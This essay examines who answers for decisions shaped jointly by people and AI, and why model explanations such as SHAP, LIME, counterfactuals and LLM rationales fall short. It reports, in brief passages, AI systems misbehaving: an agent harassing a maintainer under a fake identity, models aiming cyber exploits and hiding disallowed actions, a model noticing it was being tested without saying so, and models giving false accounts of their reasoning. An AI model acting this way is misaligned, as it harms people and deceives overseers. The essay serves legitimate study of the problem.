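# Accountability for decisions made jointly by people and AI: the limits of model explanations

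## Accountability, explanation and decisions shared between people and AI

Accountability is a relation between someone who has acted and someone entitled to ask about it. Ministers owe an account to parliaments, doctors to disciplinary tribunals, and companies to regulators. AI systems now partly shape much of this conduct, although a person usually still signs off at the end. Software scores a loan application before a bank employee opens it. A language model, which generates text in reply to a written request (a prompt), summarises a long file for an official with no time to read it. An agent, which is a model that can run commands and act through other software, carries out a series of steps that a person has allowed.

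Many researchers have responded with explainable AI (XAI), a set of methods for explaining why a model gave a particular output. These model explanations describe the model's part in a decision, but the decision also depends on how somebody worded the prompt, what they saw first, how much time they had and what their employer rewarded. People disagree about whether and how anyone should be held accountable for these other factors.

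### Bovens's definition

The word "accountability" began in bookkeeping and now covers so much that Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, compared it to a dustbin in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defined it narrowly as a relationship in which an actor, either a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum could be a court, a regulator, a manager or a person affected by the actor's decision.

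Each element excludes something often mistaken for accountability. Publishing documents is transparency, which may help a forum but does not create one. A statement that nobody can question is not an account. Consulting people before a decision is participation, because an account in this sense is given afterwards. Bovens grants, though, that actors who expect questions often behave better beforehand.

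Some scholars define accountability as explanation, debate and judgement, without requiring consequences. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of them, even if nobody ever imposes any, distinguishes giving an account from a non-committal supply of information. He prefers the word to "sanctions" because it covers bodies like ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress, partly because parliaments can act on their findings. Andrew Kun argues more bluntly in *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) that there is no accountability without a sanction. But he allows positive sanctions as well as negative ones, so his position is closer to Bovens's than it sounds. Kun also adds a last step, in which the forum's judgement leads to changes in the AI system.

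In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that the AI system itself cannot be the accountable actor. They see being answerable as an institutional status, like being a company director. An institution confers that role on someone it expects to be able to perform it, and expertise alone is not enough. An AI system cannot go to prison or feel remorse, and nobody can sue it. In one of their examples, an agent running on the open-source system OpenClaw attacked a software maintainer after code it had submitted was rejected. The agent used a made-up human identity and nobody could identify its operator, so the only identifiable actor was the agent, which could not bear any consequences. Some legal scholars have proposed placing liability on AI systems directly, but a person or organisation would still have to pay any fine.

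Accountability then falls on people and organisations, often many of them. Bovens uses the term "problem of many hands" for cases where so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who did what. A forum can hold accountable the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member it chooses, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. He considers the last option the fairest for judgement and punishment, but it requires the most knowledge of how the decision was made.

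### Responsibility, liability and answerability

Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, found that writers on medical AI use "accountability" loosely to mean liability, responsibility, transparency or answerability. Etymology doesn't help distinguish these terms. Bovens (2007) points out in *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance* that Dutch has separate words for responsibility and accountability, *verantwoordelijkheid* and *verantwoording*, but both come from the verb for answering. The concepts are still distinct, as simple cases show.

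Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves praise or blame, which usually depends on what they knew and could control. For example, a clerk notices that a claimant has left out a form and could easily mention it, but keeps quiet out of spite. The clerk deserves blame even if they broke no rule and nobody ever asks about it.

Legal liability means being subject to a legal consequence, such as having to pay damages. A delivery firm may have to pay for a crash that its driver caused, even if its managers did nothing wrong. An insurer can settle the claim without anyone giving an explanation.

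Answerability is the duty to give reasons when asked. Suppose an agency must reply to questions from a citizens' panel, and the panel can do nothing with the replies. The agency is answerable and no more than that. (Bovens doubted for this reason that public panels amount to full accountability.)

Accountability always includes answerability, but it can occur without the other two. A minister may have to explain an official's error to parliament, and perhaps resign over it, even if the minister could not have known of the error and there is no legal claim for a court to hear. Whether it is fair to burden people who had no control is a further problem, and a serious one where AI is involved.

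*An Interactionist View of Accountability*, the introduction to a Cambridge study of democratic government, treats giving reasons, debating them and enforcing a judgement as parts of accountability that can vary independently. A full account may reach a forum that lacks the time or expertise to use it, and forums with large formal powers can turn out to be "paper tigers". Better explanations from XAI improve the reasons given, but debate and enforcement may stay as weak as before.

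### Three forms of hybrid decision

A hybrid decision is one whose content both a person and an AI system shaped. The definition doesn't depend on who formally made the decision, because forming a judgement and authorising it are different acts. Richard Hill's *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) distinguishes these acts from each other and from accountability, since an executive can commit an organisation to a plan without having produced, or properly examined, the analysis behind it. Analysts and advisers made that possible long before AI. According to Hill, AI can change the volume and speed of such contributions and how easily they recombine.

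In some shared decisions, a person uses a score or ranking produced by an AI system. *The autonomy paradox* (Tony Bader, World Economic Forum, 2026) gives everyday examples, including a credit officer with a risk score, a recruiter with a shortlist and a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers. The person has little influence over the system's output beyond deciding how much weight to give it. *Beyond Transparency* (Zeynep Pamuk, 2025) notes that governments either feed such predictions into an automatic rule or show them to a human decision maker. The second use is the one discussed here.

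When a person converses with a language model, they help produce the output they then rely on by choosing what to ask and what to paste in. Their involvement may be slight or deep, and Hill distinguishes a one-off drafting request from a recurring advisory workflow. In either case, the system has no single output that would have been the same for every user.

**A person approves an agent's actions, or sets its permissions in advance.** *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for running scientific computations with AI agents. The platform has three permission settings. At "assist", the agent only answers questions and proposes changes, which the user then makes. At "approve", the default, the agent works freely inside the user's project but needs approval for riskier changes and for every workflow submission. At "autopilot", it acts without asking for approval. The agent never needs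 approval to read logs and files.

The amount of autonomy an organisation allows an AI agent changes when people contribute to a decision, and this affects accountability. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil grade this autonomy separately from what the agent can do. An agent that only advises can still make human decisions worse. When an agent acts under supervision, its failures are actions that supervisors may be able to stop or reverse. Where people set only goals and limits beforehand, failures stem mostly from the design. Where people set only policies, accountability rests with the organisation that delegated the authority. The classification is based on one company's practice and illustrated with one data-engineering agent, so it shows how a firm can assign accountability but not whether doing so works.

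One open question in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) is how to stop users from drifting into meaningless approvals. A person who clicks yes forty times a morning has the formal right to refuse, but may lack effective control, meaning the knowledge, time, authority and practical means to change the outcome.

### What "why was this decided?" can mean

Suppose a bank refuses a loan after a credit officer has read a risk score, and the applicant asks why. One answer is that the model gave a high score because of two missed payments. Another is that the officer accepted the score because it fitted the payslips, or perhaps because disagreeing meant filling in a long form. A third is that the bank put the score at the top of the screen and allowed ten minutes per application because it wanted to handle more applications. All three can be true, but each requires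 evidence from different people. A developer who can explain the score perfectly may know nothing about the form officers must fill in to disagree with it.

Pamuk divides the question more finely, into five things that somebody might have to justify:

- why this person's case received this decision;
- why the decision rule is a good one;
- why the system optimises the measure it does;
- how, and how well, its makers trained it to do so;
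- what the system does to society, including who gains and who loses.

According to Pamuk, most technical explanation deals with the first two, and the rest include the choices people made in designing and deploying the system. Pamuk also distinguishes explanation from justification. A parent's postcode might explain why a child-protection algorithm gave a family a high risk score, but it would not show that the score was appropriate, because judging that requires a standard from outside the model.

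Pamuk's list omits the official who accepts the output, which is a real gap when the decision is hybrid. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that flags fake reviews, helps to fill it. Participants wanted to know why the classifier had decided as it did, and also why the review itself was fake or genuine, which is a question about the world. An official who can say only "the score was high" has reported the model's answer without giving their own reason for believing it. Whether officials have such reasons depends in turn on the organisation. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) points out that considering an explanation takes working time, which management has to provide.

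### The thesis and its rival

The thesis under test is that accountability should attach to decision conditions, meaning the prompts, order of information, time, workload, incentives, authority to disagree and access to evidence under which a decision forms. Whoever sets those conditions should have to explain and justify them to a forum, and face consequences if the justification fails. Bader argues briefly that a signature identifies the person who was accountable but leaves out who or what shaped the decision by ranking the options and setting the default. Bader's article is a businessman's opinion piece with no data on this point, but Hill's distinction between forming and authorising a decision gives the argument a more careful basis.

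The rival view holds that explaining the model is central. In its common form, as in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), the reasoning goes: when an AI system causes harm, somebody must trace how it reached its output in order to find the fault and assign responsibility; an opaque model blocks the tracing; so accountability needs explainability. A stronger form builds the account into the decision-maker. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), which concerns matching patients to clinical trials, defines an accountable decision-maker as a function

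$$\mathrm{DECIDE}(y, x, \Pi) = (d, \gamma, \rho, \delta).$$

Here $y$ is a specification of constraints (for a trial, its entry criteria), $x$ is the case and $\Pi$ is a set of policies. The function returns the decision $d$, eligible or ineligible, along with a logical derivation $\gamma$, the assumptions $\rho$ on which the decision rests, and the conditions $\delta$ that would reverse the decision if they changed. A logic solver derives all of these outputs, so people can inspect the result, override it and rerun the derivation. This is a far better account than most officials give, but by Bovens's definition it is still only an account, because the formula includes no forum and no consequences.

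Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, try to connect the two by treating the model as a "proxy actor" whose written rationale serves as its account. They accept that the rationale may not report what really produced the output, but reply that forums also judge people by the explanations they offer. The reply seems too quick, because a person who gives a false account risks something by it. Their own experiment also supports looking at the conditions under which a decision is made. They trained three fairly small models on norms about fairness and cheating, or on an inverted version of those norms, and posed 100 moral dilemmas. Inverted training shifted the rationales from safety towards self-interest, but a system prompt, the standing instruction written by whoever deploys a model, could suppress the pattern or bring it out, so the account depended in part on the deployer's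 instructions.

Stefan Buijsman's *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) makes the best case for the rival view. A person who accepts all the facts in a decision but disputes the reasoning needs to know what the reasoning was. An organisation that wants to stop a mistake from recurring needs to know why it happened, and if the official simply followed an opaque system, the inquiry can go no further. Buijsman then qualifies the demand for explanation, which narrows the dispute considerably. Somebody must be able to explain the final decision, and people can sometimes do that when an opaque system plays a supporting role, provided that their job is more than checking its outputs. But designing that role means setting decision conditions.

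The rival view would gain support if model explanations reliably let people catch bad outputs and let forums trace errors to their source. If decisions change with the workload or the prompt while the model stays the same, an explanation of the model cannot fully account for them, which would support the thesis. The thesis also carries the risk that, because many people shape the conditions in which a decision is made, blaming those conditions could become another way for everyone to avoid answering for it.

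### An invented case

The following case is invented.

A caseworker in a public benefits office opens a claim and sees a fraud score of 60 out of 100. The caseworker gives the file to a language model with the prompt "list the inconsistencies in this file". The office requires the caseworker to close 60 files in an eight-hour day, an average of eight minutes each. The caseworker signs a refusal that later proves wrong.

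## What explanation methods show about a model

If the claimant in the invented case asks where the fraud score of 60 came from, the office could divide the score among the facts in the claim, or look for a change to those facts that would have lowered it. The office could also ask the language model that read the file why it wrote what it did. These methods compute different things, so anyone who receives a result needs to know which method produced it.

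### Shapley values

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, is a widely used way to divide a score among features, the pieces of information the model uses. It gives each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The arithmetic comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide the gains from a joint effort among the participants. SHAP treats the features as the participants and the prediction as the gain.

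To do this, the software needs to know what the model's score would be with a feature absent. Most models can't run with a gap in the data, so the software fills the gap with a value from a comparison case, called the baseline. Suppose the fraud model reacts to only two facts, missing documents and a recent change of address. The baseline is a claim with neither. That leaves four combinations to run:

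| Facts in the claim | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither (the baseline) | 20 |
| Missing documents only | 35 |
| Address change only | 30 |
| Both (the actual claim) | 60 |

The two facts together raise the score by 40 points. If the missing documents come first, they add 15 points and the address change then adds 25. In the opposite order, the address change adds 10 and the missing documents add 30. Neither order has a better claim to be the right one, so the method averages them:

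$$\phi_{\text{documents}} = \frac{15 + 30}{2} = 22.5, \qquad \phi_{\text{address}} = \frac{25 + 10}{2} = 17.5.$$

The contributions add up to 40. For a model with $d$ features, the contribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

$N$ is the set of all features, $S is any group of them that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's score when only the features in $S$ keep their real values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up contributions in this way, only one has a certain set of desirable properties. The number of combinations doubles with every extra feature, so the software usually estimates the answer from a sample.

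Even in this small example, averaging hides how the two facts interact. Separately, they add 15 and 10 points, but together they add 40. The method splits the extra 15 points evenly between them, so a claimant who saw only "22.5 and 17.5" could not tell that the model treats the combination as especially suspicious.

### Local surrogate models

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, had already proposed another method, LIME. It approximates the complicated model near a single case with a simple formula, typically a weighted sum, known as a "local surrogate". The software makes altered copies of the case by switching features off, runs each copy through the original model, and fits the formula to the scores. Copies that resemble the real case count for more in the fit. The weights in the formula are the explanation.

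With the fraud score, the copy furthest from the real claim is the one with both facts switched off. Suppose the fit ignores that copy altogether, which is the extreme version of giving it less weight. The formula that matches the other three scores is

$$\text{score} \approx 5 + 30 \times (\text{documents missing}) + 25 \times (\text{address changed}),$$

where each bracket is 1 if the fact is present and 0 if it isn't. The weights are now 30 and 25, compared with 22.5 and 17.5 from SHAP, for the same model and the same claim. Neither calculation contains a mistake. The surrogate describes what happens when one fact at a time changes in this claim, and it does that exactly. Applied to an ordinary claim with neither fact, though, it predicts a score of 5 when the model would give 20.

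*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares such approximations to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but breaks down at very large or very small scales. Engineers know roughly where those limits are, but the paper criticizes XAI researchers for generally avoiding working out the equivalent limits for their own approximations. An expert can still use a surrogate to explore how a model behaves around a case, but a claimant who receives two weights in a letter can't tell how far they apply.

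### From a score to a refusal

These methods explain why the score was 60, but not why a score of 60 led to a refusal. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) argues that explaining a prediction is different from explaining a decision. A bank may lend to somebody with a fairly high probability of default if the interest rate is high enough. The prediction is the same whether or not the bank lends, and the decision depends on costs, benefits and a cut-off that somebody chose.

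The invented case has no automatic cut-off, but adding one shows the difference. Suppose the office told its caseworkers to refuse every claim scoring at or above a threshold. Supplying the documents would have lowered the score to 30, and it would have been 35 without the address change.

| Threshold for refusal | What would have avoided the refusal |
|---|---|
| 50 | Complete documents, or no address change |
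| 32 | Complete documents |
| 25 | Only both together |

The SHAP contributions are 22.5 and 17.5 in every row. With a threshold of 32, the address change accounts for 17.5 points of the score, but the office would have refused the claim even without it. The claimant can't tell from the contributions alone which row applies.

The right-hand column consists of counterfactual explanations. Fernández-Loría and his co-authors define one as a set of inputs with two properties: changing the whole set changes the decision, and changing only part of it does not. Their definition applies to the system's decision, including the threshold, where many other counterfactual methods deal only with the model's prediction. For numerical data, Mittelstadt and colleagues describe the search as an optimisation problem:

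$$\arg\min_{c}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(c) - T\bigr)^2 + d(c, x).$$

The software looks for an altered case $c$ that gets the target result $T$ from the model $f$ while staying as close as possible to the real case $x$. The function $d$ measures the distance between the two cases, and the multiplier $\lambda$ sets how large the penalty is when $c$ misses the target.

The software can check a counterfactual without approximation by running the altered case through the actual model. Choosing which counterfactual to give is harder. At a threshold of 50, two explanations are correct, and only one helps the claimant, who can send in documents but can't undo a move. Somebody has to decide which changes are realistic and which explanation to send. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that an organisation could use this freedom to discourage people from contesting a decision.

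Even a perfect counterfactual for a threshold rule would leave out most of what happened in the invented case. The caseworker had about eight minutes and a list of inconsistencies from a language model, and nobody can recover either fact by rerunning the fraud model. Barot (2024) also points out, in *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, written for the French data protection authority's research lab, that an official must already know a score's scale and critical thresholds to judge whether it is sensible.

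*Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) gives an example from sales. An AI tool suggests a price to a salesman and lists the main features behind it, including sales quotas, costs and what other clients paid. He makes the offer and the client walks out. The list may be accurate, but the offer could have failed because of the company's history with that client, or budget cuts that came after the model was trained. Knowing that most of his colleagues had rejected the tool's price might have helped him more.

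### What the methods are good for

These limits matter less when the question is about the model, as it often is for developers and auditors. If a developer sees a large contribution from "address change" on the claim of somebody who has never moved, they have probably found an error in the data. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME with simulated and real users on similar tasks, including choosing between two classifiers, improving an untrustworthy one, and working out why a classifier should not be trusted.

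Auditors can also look for features that the model shouldn't be using. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that a high Shapley value for age or race indicates that it contributed substantially to the prediction, which may be a legal problem. In a counterfactual test, which is simpler, the auditor changes only the applicant's age and checks whether the result changes. Finding no problem is weaker evidence than finding one, because a model that doesn't use race can still use postcodes as a proxy for it. An explanation that mentions only the postcode may then make the decision look more acceptable than it is.

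For applicants, the most useful product is probably the counterfactual. "With complete documents, your claim would have scored 30" is short, and the office can verify it by running the model again. It also gives the claimant something to do or to dispute. (How explanations affect the official who reads them is a separate question, and the evidence there is less encouraging.)

Buijsman argues for explanation on the grounds that an organisation can't stop a mistake from recurring unless it knows why the mistake happened. This argument holds up well for mistakes inside the model, but only if the explanation is accurate.

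### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what produced the model's output. An explanation can be clear and plausible but unfaithful, and a reader usually cannot tell when it is.

Part of the difficulty is that a contribution is only defined relative to a baseline, which somebody has to choose. In the fraud example, the baseline was a claim with no address change. Suppose the office serves a district full of students, and an analyst decides that the normal claim there includes a recent move. The baseline score is then 30, so the missing documents account for the whole rise from 30 to 60 and the address change contributes zero, although the model, the claim and its score haven't changed. An auditor checking whether the model penalises people for moving would get opposite impressions from the two reports.

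Data in tables rarely has a neutral baseline for analysts to use when explaining a model's output. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of different versions of Shapley values, choosing zero, the mean or the median as the baseline can fundamentally change the attribution. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of a loan model that can't run without a salary. The analyst must therefore compare the applicant's salary with another one, and it's unclear which.

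To fill the gaps, the software can draw replacement values from the whole dataset or only from cases that share the applicant's other characteristics. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two approaches agree in general only when the features are independent. Real features seldom are. For example, people who have just moved probably lose more documents.

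Sarpong and Commey surveyed 105 works and concluded that no feature-attribution method is free of assumptions. They describe earlier research in which Krishna and co-authors compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The methods often ranked the same features quite differently, with a median rank correlation below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). Bilodeau and co-authors then proved that no feature-attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements all at once, so some disagreement is unavoidable. Other researchers showed that people can manipulate a system to produce almost any attribution they want while barely changing its predictions.

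More recent work has found that a single method can give different explanations for the same prediction. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP repeatedly on the same trained model and the same case, changing only the random sample of comparison data. In one of their examples, a model predicts with high confidence that an applicant is a bad credit risk. The first run lists the main reasons as credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, while the second lists savings, checking account status and credit history. An applicant who wanted to improve their chances would do different things depending on which list the bank sent.

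How often the leading feature changes between runs depends heavily on the data. With one type of neural network and 100 comparison cases per run, the usual leading feature came first in about 96 to 97% of runs on two small datasets (German credit records and diabetes). On a much larger credit dataset, it came first in only 70% of runs, and pairs of runs disagreed about the leading feature 42.9% of the time. A better sampling method reduced the disagreement rate to 32%. The experiment could not fully separate the effect of the comparison data from other randomness in the software, but that makes little difference to an applicant, who receives the output of only one run.

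Summarising the comparison data into a few representative clusters made the results far more consistent between runs, but did not reliably make them accurate. On the large credit dataset, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full comparison data by more than the researchers' reference level in 78 to 90% of comparisons, because clustering changes the baseline. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of results over several runs. This can be slow, since one run over 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on a single high-end processor.

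Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist to get researchers to state their assumptions along with their results. They think it is usually a mistake to ask which of two methods is correct, since the methods rest on different assumptions. This seems right as mathematics, but it means that an organisation could try several baselines and methods after a complaint and report whichever reasons looked best. A forum that knows about the choice can at least ask who made it and when, a question about people's conduct that no attribution method can answer.

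### Rationales written by language models

If the caseworker's language model lists the address change as an inconsistency and the caseworker asks why, the model will generate fluent reasons. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that these reasons do not explain the output in the way SHAP and LIME aim to.

Sarkar argues that a language model explains an answer the same way it produced it, by predicting one piece of text after another. The result is text that fits the request. A real account of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, the model's parameters or the internal activity that produced the answer. If the model has no access to that information while it writes the explanation, the explanation can't be a report of it. Asking for the answer and the reasons in a single prompt may improve the answer, but Sarkar thinks it doesn't solve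 this problem. He calls such explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they appear to describe.

One example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief with cases invented by ChatGPT. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it replied that they were and that legal databases contained them.

Sarkar's argument shows that nothing in the procedure guarantees a faithful explanation. A model could still describe its own behaviour correctly, and only experiments can show how often it does. The experiments available in 2024 were discouraging. Sarkar cites several in which models misrepresented the reasons for their outputs. Barot describes a test on medical images in which a model often chose the right diagnosis, sometimes more accurately than physicians, while misreading the image and reasoning badly from it. Those models are now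 old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

Sarkar does see a use for these texts, and it applies to the caseworker. If the model's output includes the claim that page 3 and page 11 give different addresses, a caseworker who has time can open both pages and check. The truth of that claim doesn't depend on how the model produced it, so in Pamuk's terms the reply can help to justify the output even if it fails to explain it.

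### What changes a rationale

People can greatly alter such rationales without changing the question, as Nguyen and colleagues found in *Follow the Norm*. They used three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Pixtral families, each with roughly 9 to 12 billion parameters. Each model had three versions: the original, one fine-tuned (given a small amount of extra training) to follow norms, and one fine-tuned to break them. The training data covered about 2,900 everyday situations with rules of thumb drawn originally from Reddit. For the norm-breaking version, another language model wrote contrary, self-interested rules.

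The 100 dilemmas came from two templates. In one, the model is a personal assistant that discovers a secret the user is keeping from a partner. In the other, it is an administrator that learns an unqualified person was selected because of favouritism. The model had to choose whether to conceal or reveal the information, and give its reason. Each version faced the dilemmas with no added instruction, with a system prompt favouring honesty and fairness, and with a prompt favouring the opposite. Two researchers then classified 180 rationales per model without knowing which condition each came from.

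With no added instruction, 40% of the original Llama model's rationales cited rules or professional boundaries, and another 40% cited moral principles. After norm-breaking training, 85% cited self-interest, such as protecting a reputation. With the honesty prompt, every rationale from all three versions of Llama cited moral principles. With the opposite prompt, 85% of the original model's rationales cited self-interest, even though it had received no extra training.

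The other models responded less clearly. After norm-breaking training, about 65% of Pixtral's rationales appealed to self-interest, although many of its outputs were incoherent, and about 70% of Qwen's rationales were still moral. These percentages are rough, because 180 rationales over nine conditions is only 20 per condition. The norm-breaking training texts were also more than twice as long as the others, so part of the effect may be due to style.

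The most interesting result for accountability is that retraining the model and rewriting its prompt produced the same pattern of reasons, with matching figures of 85%, though different people may be responsible for each change. A forum that read only the rationales could not tell whether to question whoever trained the model or whoever wrote the prompt. It would also need the prompt and a history of the training, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping these records with the rationales. Their study did not compare the rationales with the models' internal activity, so it does not show whether any of the rationales were faithful.

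The norm-breaking models also produced clear and consistent reasons for their choices. The researchers point out that a forum can more easily challenge a muddled justification for a harmful act than a coherent one.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Interpretability research could in principle answer Sarkar's objection, because it examines the numbers inside a model while it runs. For years researchers aimed for a complete account of the mechanism, but the leading groups now have more modest aims. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific problems and measuring the results. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team there now favours work likely to help with safety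 within about 6 to 18 months.

One of the reasons Lindsey gives is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their steps, so their written reasoning is an incomplete record of what they did. Another is that AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude, have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, so there is a growing need to find out what led to such behaviour. This is close to the tracing that supporters of model explanation say accountability requires.

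Some newer tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model as a pair. The first turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the second reconstructs the snapshot from the description alone. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. When Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes recognised that it was being tested without mentioning this in its output.

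This method improves on asking the model because the description starts from the model's internal activity. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful or even readable descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods. Lindsey argues that as models do more reasoning without writing it out, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect internal activity directly.

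Some researchers are still pursuing a detailed account of the mechanisms inside models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Goodfire, reports that the individual units inside a language model, long considered too tangled to study directly, can be described concisely and behave predictably. If that holds up across models, such an account may be closer than the change of priorities elsewhere suggests.

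An account of the model's internal activity would still be for specialists. Ehsan and Riedl ask how knowing what activates neuron 2142 would help a schoolboy using ChatGPT for his homework, and a benefits claimant would have little more use for it. Many organisations also use a language model through a supplier's interface that shows them only the text, not the internal activity, so the benefits office might have to ask the supplier to investigate.

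## Whether explanations make the person's decision accountable

Suppose the caseworker in the invented case had seen an explanation next to the fraud score: 22.5 points for missing documents and 17.5 for a change of address. Many people would then find it fairer to hold the caseworker accountable for the wrongful refusal, because the caseworker knew what lay behind the score and accepted it. This reasoning has four premises:

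1. The explanation is faithful to the model.
2. The person deciding reads the explanation and understands it.
3. Understanding it lets the person tell good advice from bad.
4. A person who can tell good advice from bad can fairly answer for the result.

The conclusion needs all four premises. The first holds only in some cases, because whether an explanation is faithful depends on the method and on choices such as the baseline. Researchers have tested the second and third on people. The fourth is mainly a moral claim, which experiments can inform but can't settle.

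### Reading and understanding

People who see an explanation may not read it. In their experiment for *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) guarded against this by displaying the text word by word, with occasional quarter-second pauses, and letting participants answer only once it was complete. A caseworker with eight minutes per file would probably not want this delay.

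People may also read an explanation without learning much about the model. A common test of understanding is whether someone can predict the model's output for a new case. Buijsman reviews experiments in which participants who saw feature contributions or counterfactuals did no better on this test than people who saw neither. He infers that these experiments provide little evidence about how real understanding would affect decisions, because the participants never acquired it. This is a reasonable defence of the third premise, but it implies that the second often fails with current methods.

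Ordinary prose may explain a model's reasoning better than numbers do. Marusich and colleagues describe earlier research in which a language model turned SHAP contributions into short narratives. The narratives tended to greatly improve readers' understanding of the model's reasoning, but they did not affect whether readers' decisions agreed with the AI's.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) showed participants a chart of how biased an AI system was and against whom. They refined the design with pilot participants and made a short video on how to read the chart. Participants identified the amount of bias correctly 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. The researchers call this a high degree of understanding, but more than a third of the answers about the chart's basic message were wrong.

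Misreading an explanation can be worse than not having one. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists seven defects: an explanation can be unfaithful, irrelevant, unstable, incoherent, unnecessary, cherry-picked, or so revealing that it exposes private or proprietary information. Incoherent explanations include those that are too complex for the reader. In one hypothetical example, a credit officer receives SHAP values for 20 features, can't interpret them, and ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending. In another, a model predicts that a defendant has a low risk of reoffending, and the explanation lists the most important features as unstable employment, little community support and a criminal record. The judge mistakes these for reasons for concern and rejects a plea agreement.

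Martens and colleagues also warn of an illusion of understanding, in which people believe they understand a model when they do not. Someone under this illusion would sincerely tell a forum that they had understood the model's advice.

### Telling good advice from bad

An explanation can lead people to follow advice more often without helping them choose which advice to follow. To detect this, an experiment has to include bad advice and count separately how often people follow it.

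In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 online participants to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants made their own judgement, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. For 102 of them, the answer came with SHAP contributions. The model was originally 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its input data until it was wrong on half of the cars. Participants got no feedback on their performance.

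On average, each participant switched from a wrong judgement to correct advice 0.6 times, and from a correct judgement to wrong advice about once. Seeing explanations made little difference to either. The correlation between seeing explanations and following wrong advice was 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size, and the correlation with following correct advice was even lower.

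The study's main finding concerns how transparent people felt the system to be, which they reported in a questionnaire. Those who found it more transparent followed more correct advice and more wrong advice, by almost exactly the same amount (0.174 and 0.173 in the statistical model). For wrong advice, the researchers split the total into three parts:

$$-0.255 + 0.217 + 0.211 = 0.173.$$

The negative number is the direct association, which suggests that a sense of transparency can help people resist errors. The second number reflects a tendency to see the outcome as the AI's responsibility, and the third reflects trust in the AI's competence. The last two together more than cancel the benefit.

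This account of how explanations might backfire is plausible, but the experiment only partly tests it. The researchers randomly assigned explanations, but they measured feelings of transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the task. Following the AI on several cars might have led people to say that it seemed competent and was responsible for the result, rather than those attitudes leading them to follow it.

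Marusich and colleagues tested written explanations on a larger group. They recruited 320 people, 40 for each of eight conditions, to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone's income exceeded a threshold. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right in roughly 67 to 76% of cases, depending on the task and prompt. One group saw only the predictions. The others also saw explanations by GPT-4o in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

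Explanations of any style made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, but this effect tapered off when the texts were written to be extremely persuasive, perhaps because readers found them unconvincing. People who saw only a prediction followed it noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to spot errors. With explanations, they followed wrong predictions more often. This increase was at least as large as the increase for right predictions, and the gap between the two narrowed.

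The researchers had not planned this last analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the finding on accuracy. GPT-4o is also an old model now. Marusich and colleagues compared its texts with those of newer models and did not expect substantially different results, but they did not repeat the experiment with people.

Still, the result makes sense, because a language model can write a fluent case for a wrong prediction as easily as for a right one. A reader who can't check the facts can judge only the quality of the writing, which is weak evidence of whether the prediction is correct.

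### Right answers with wrong reasons

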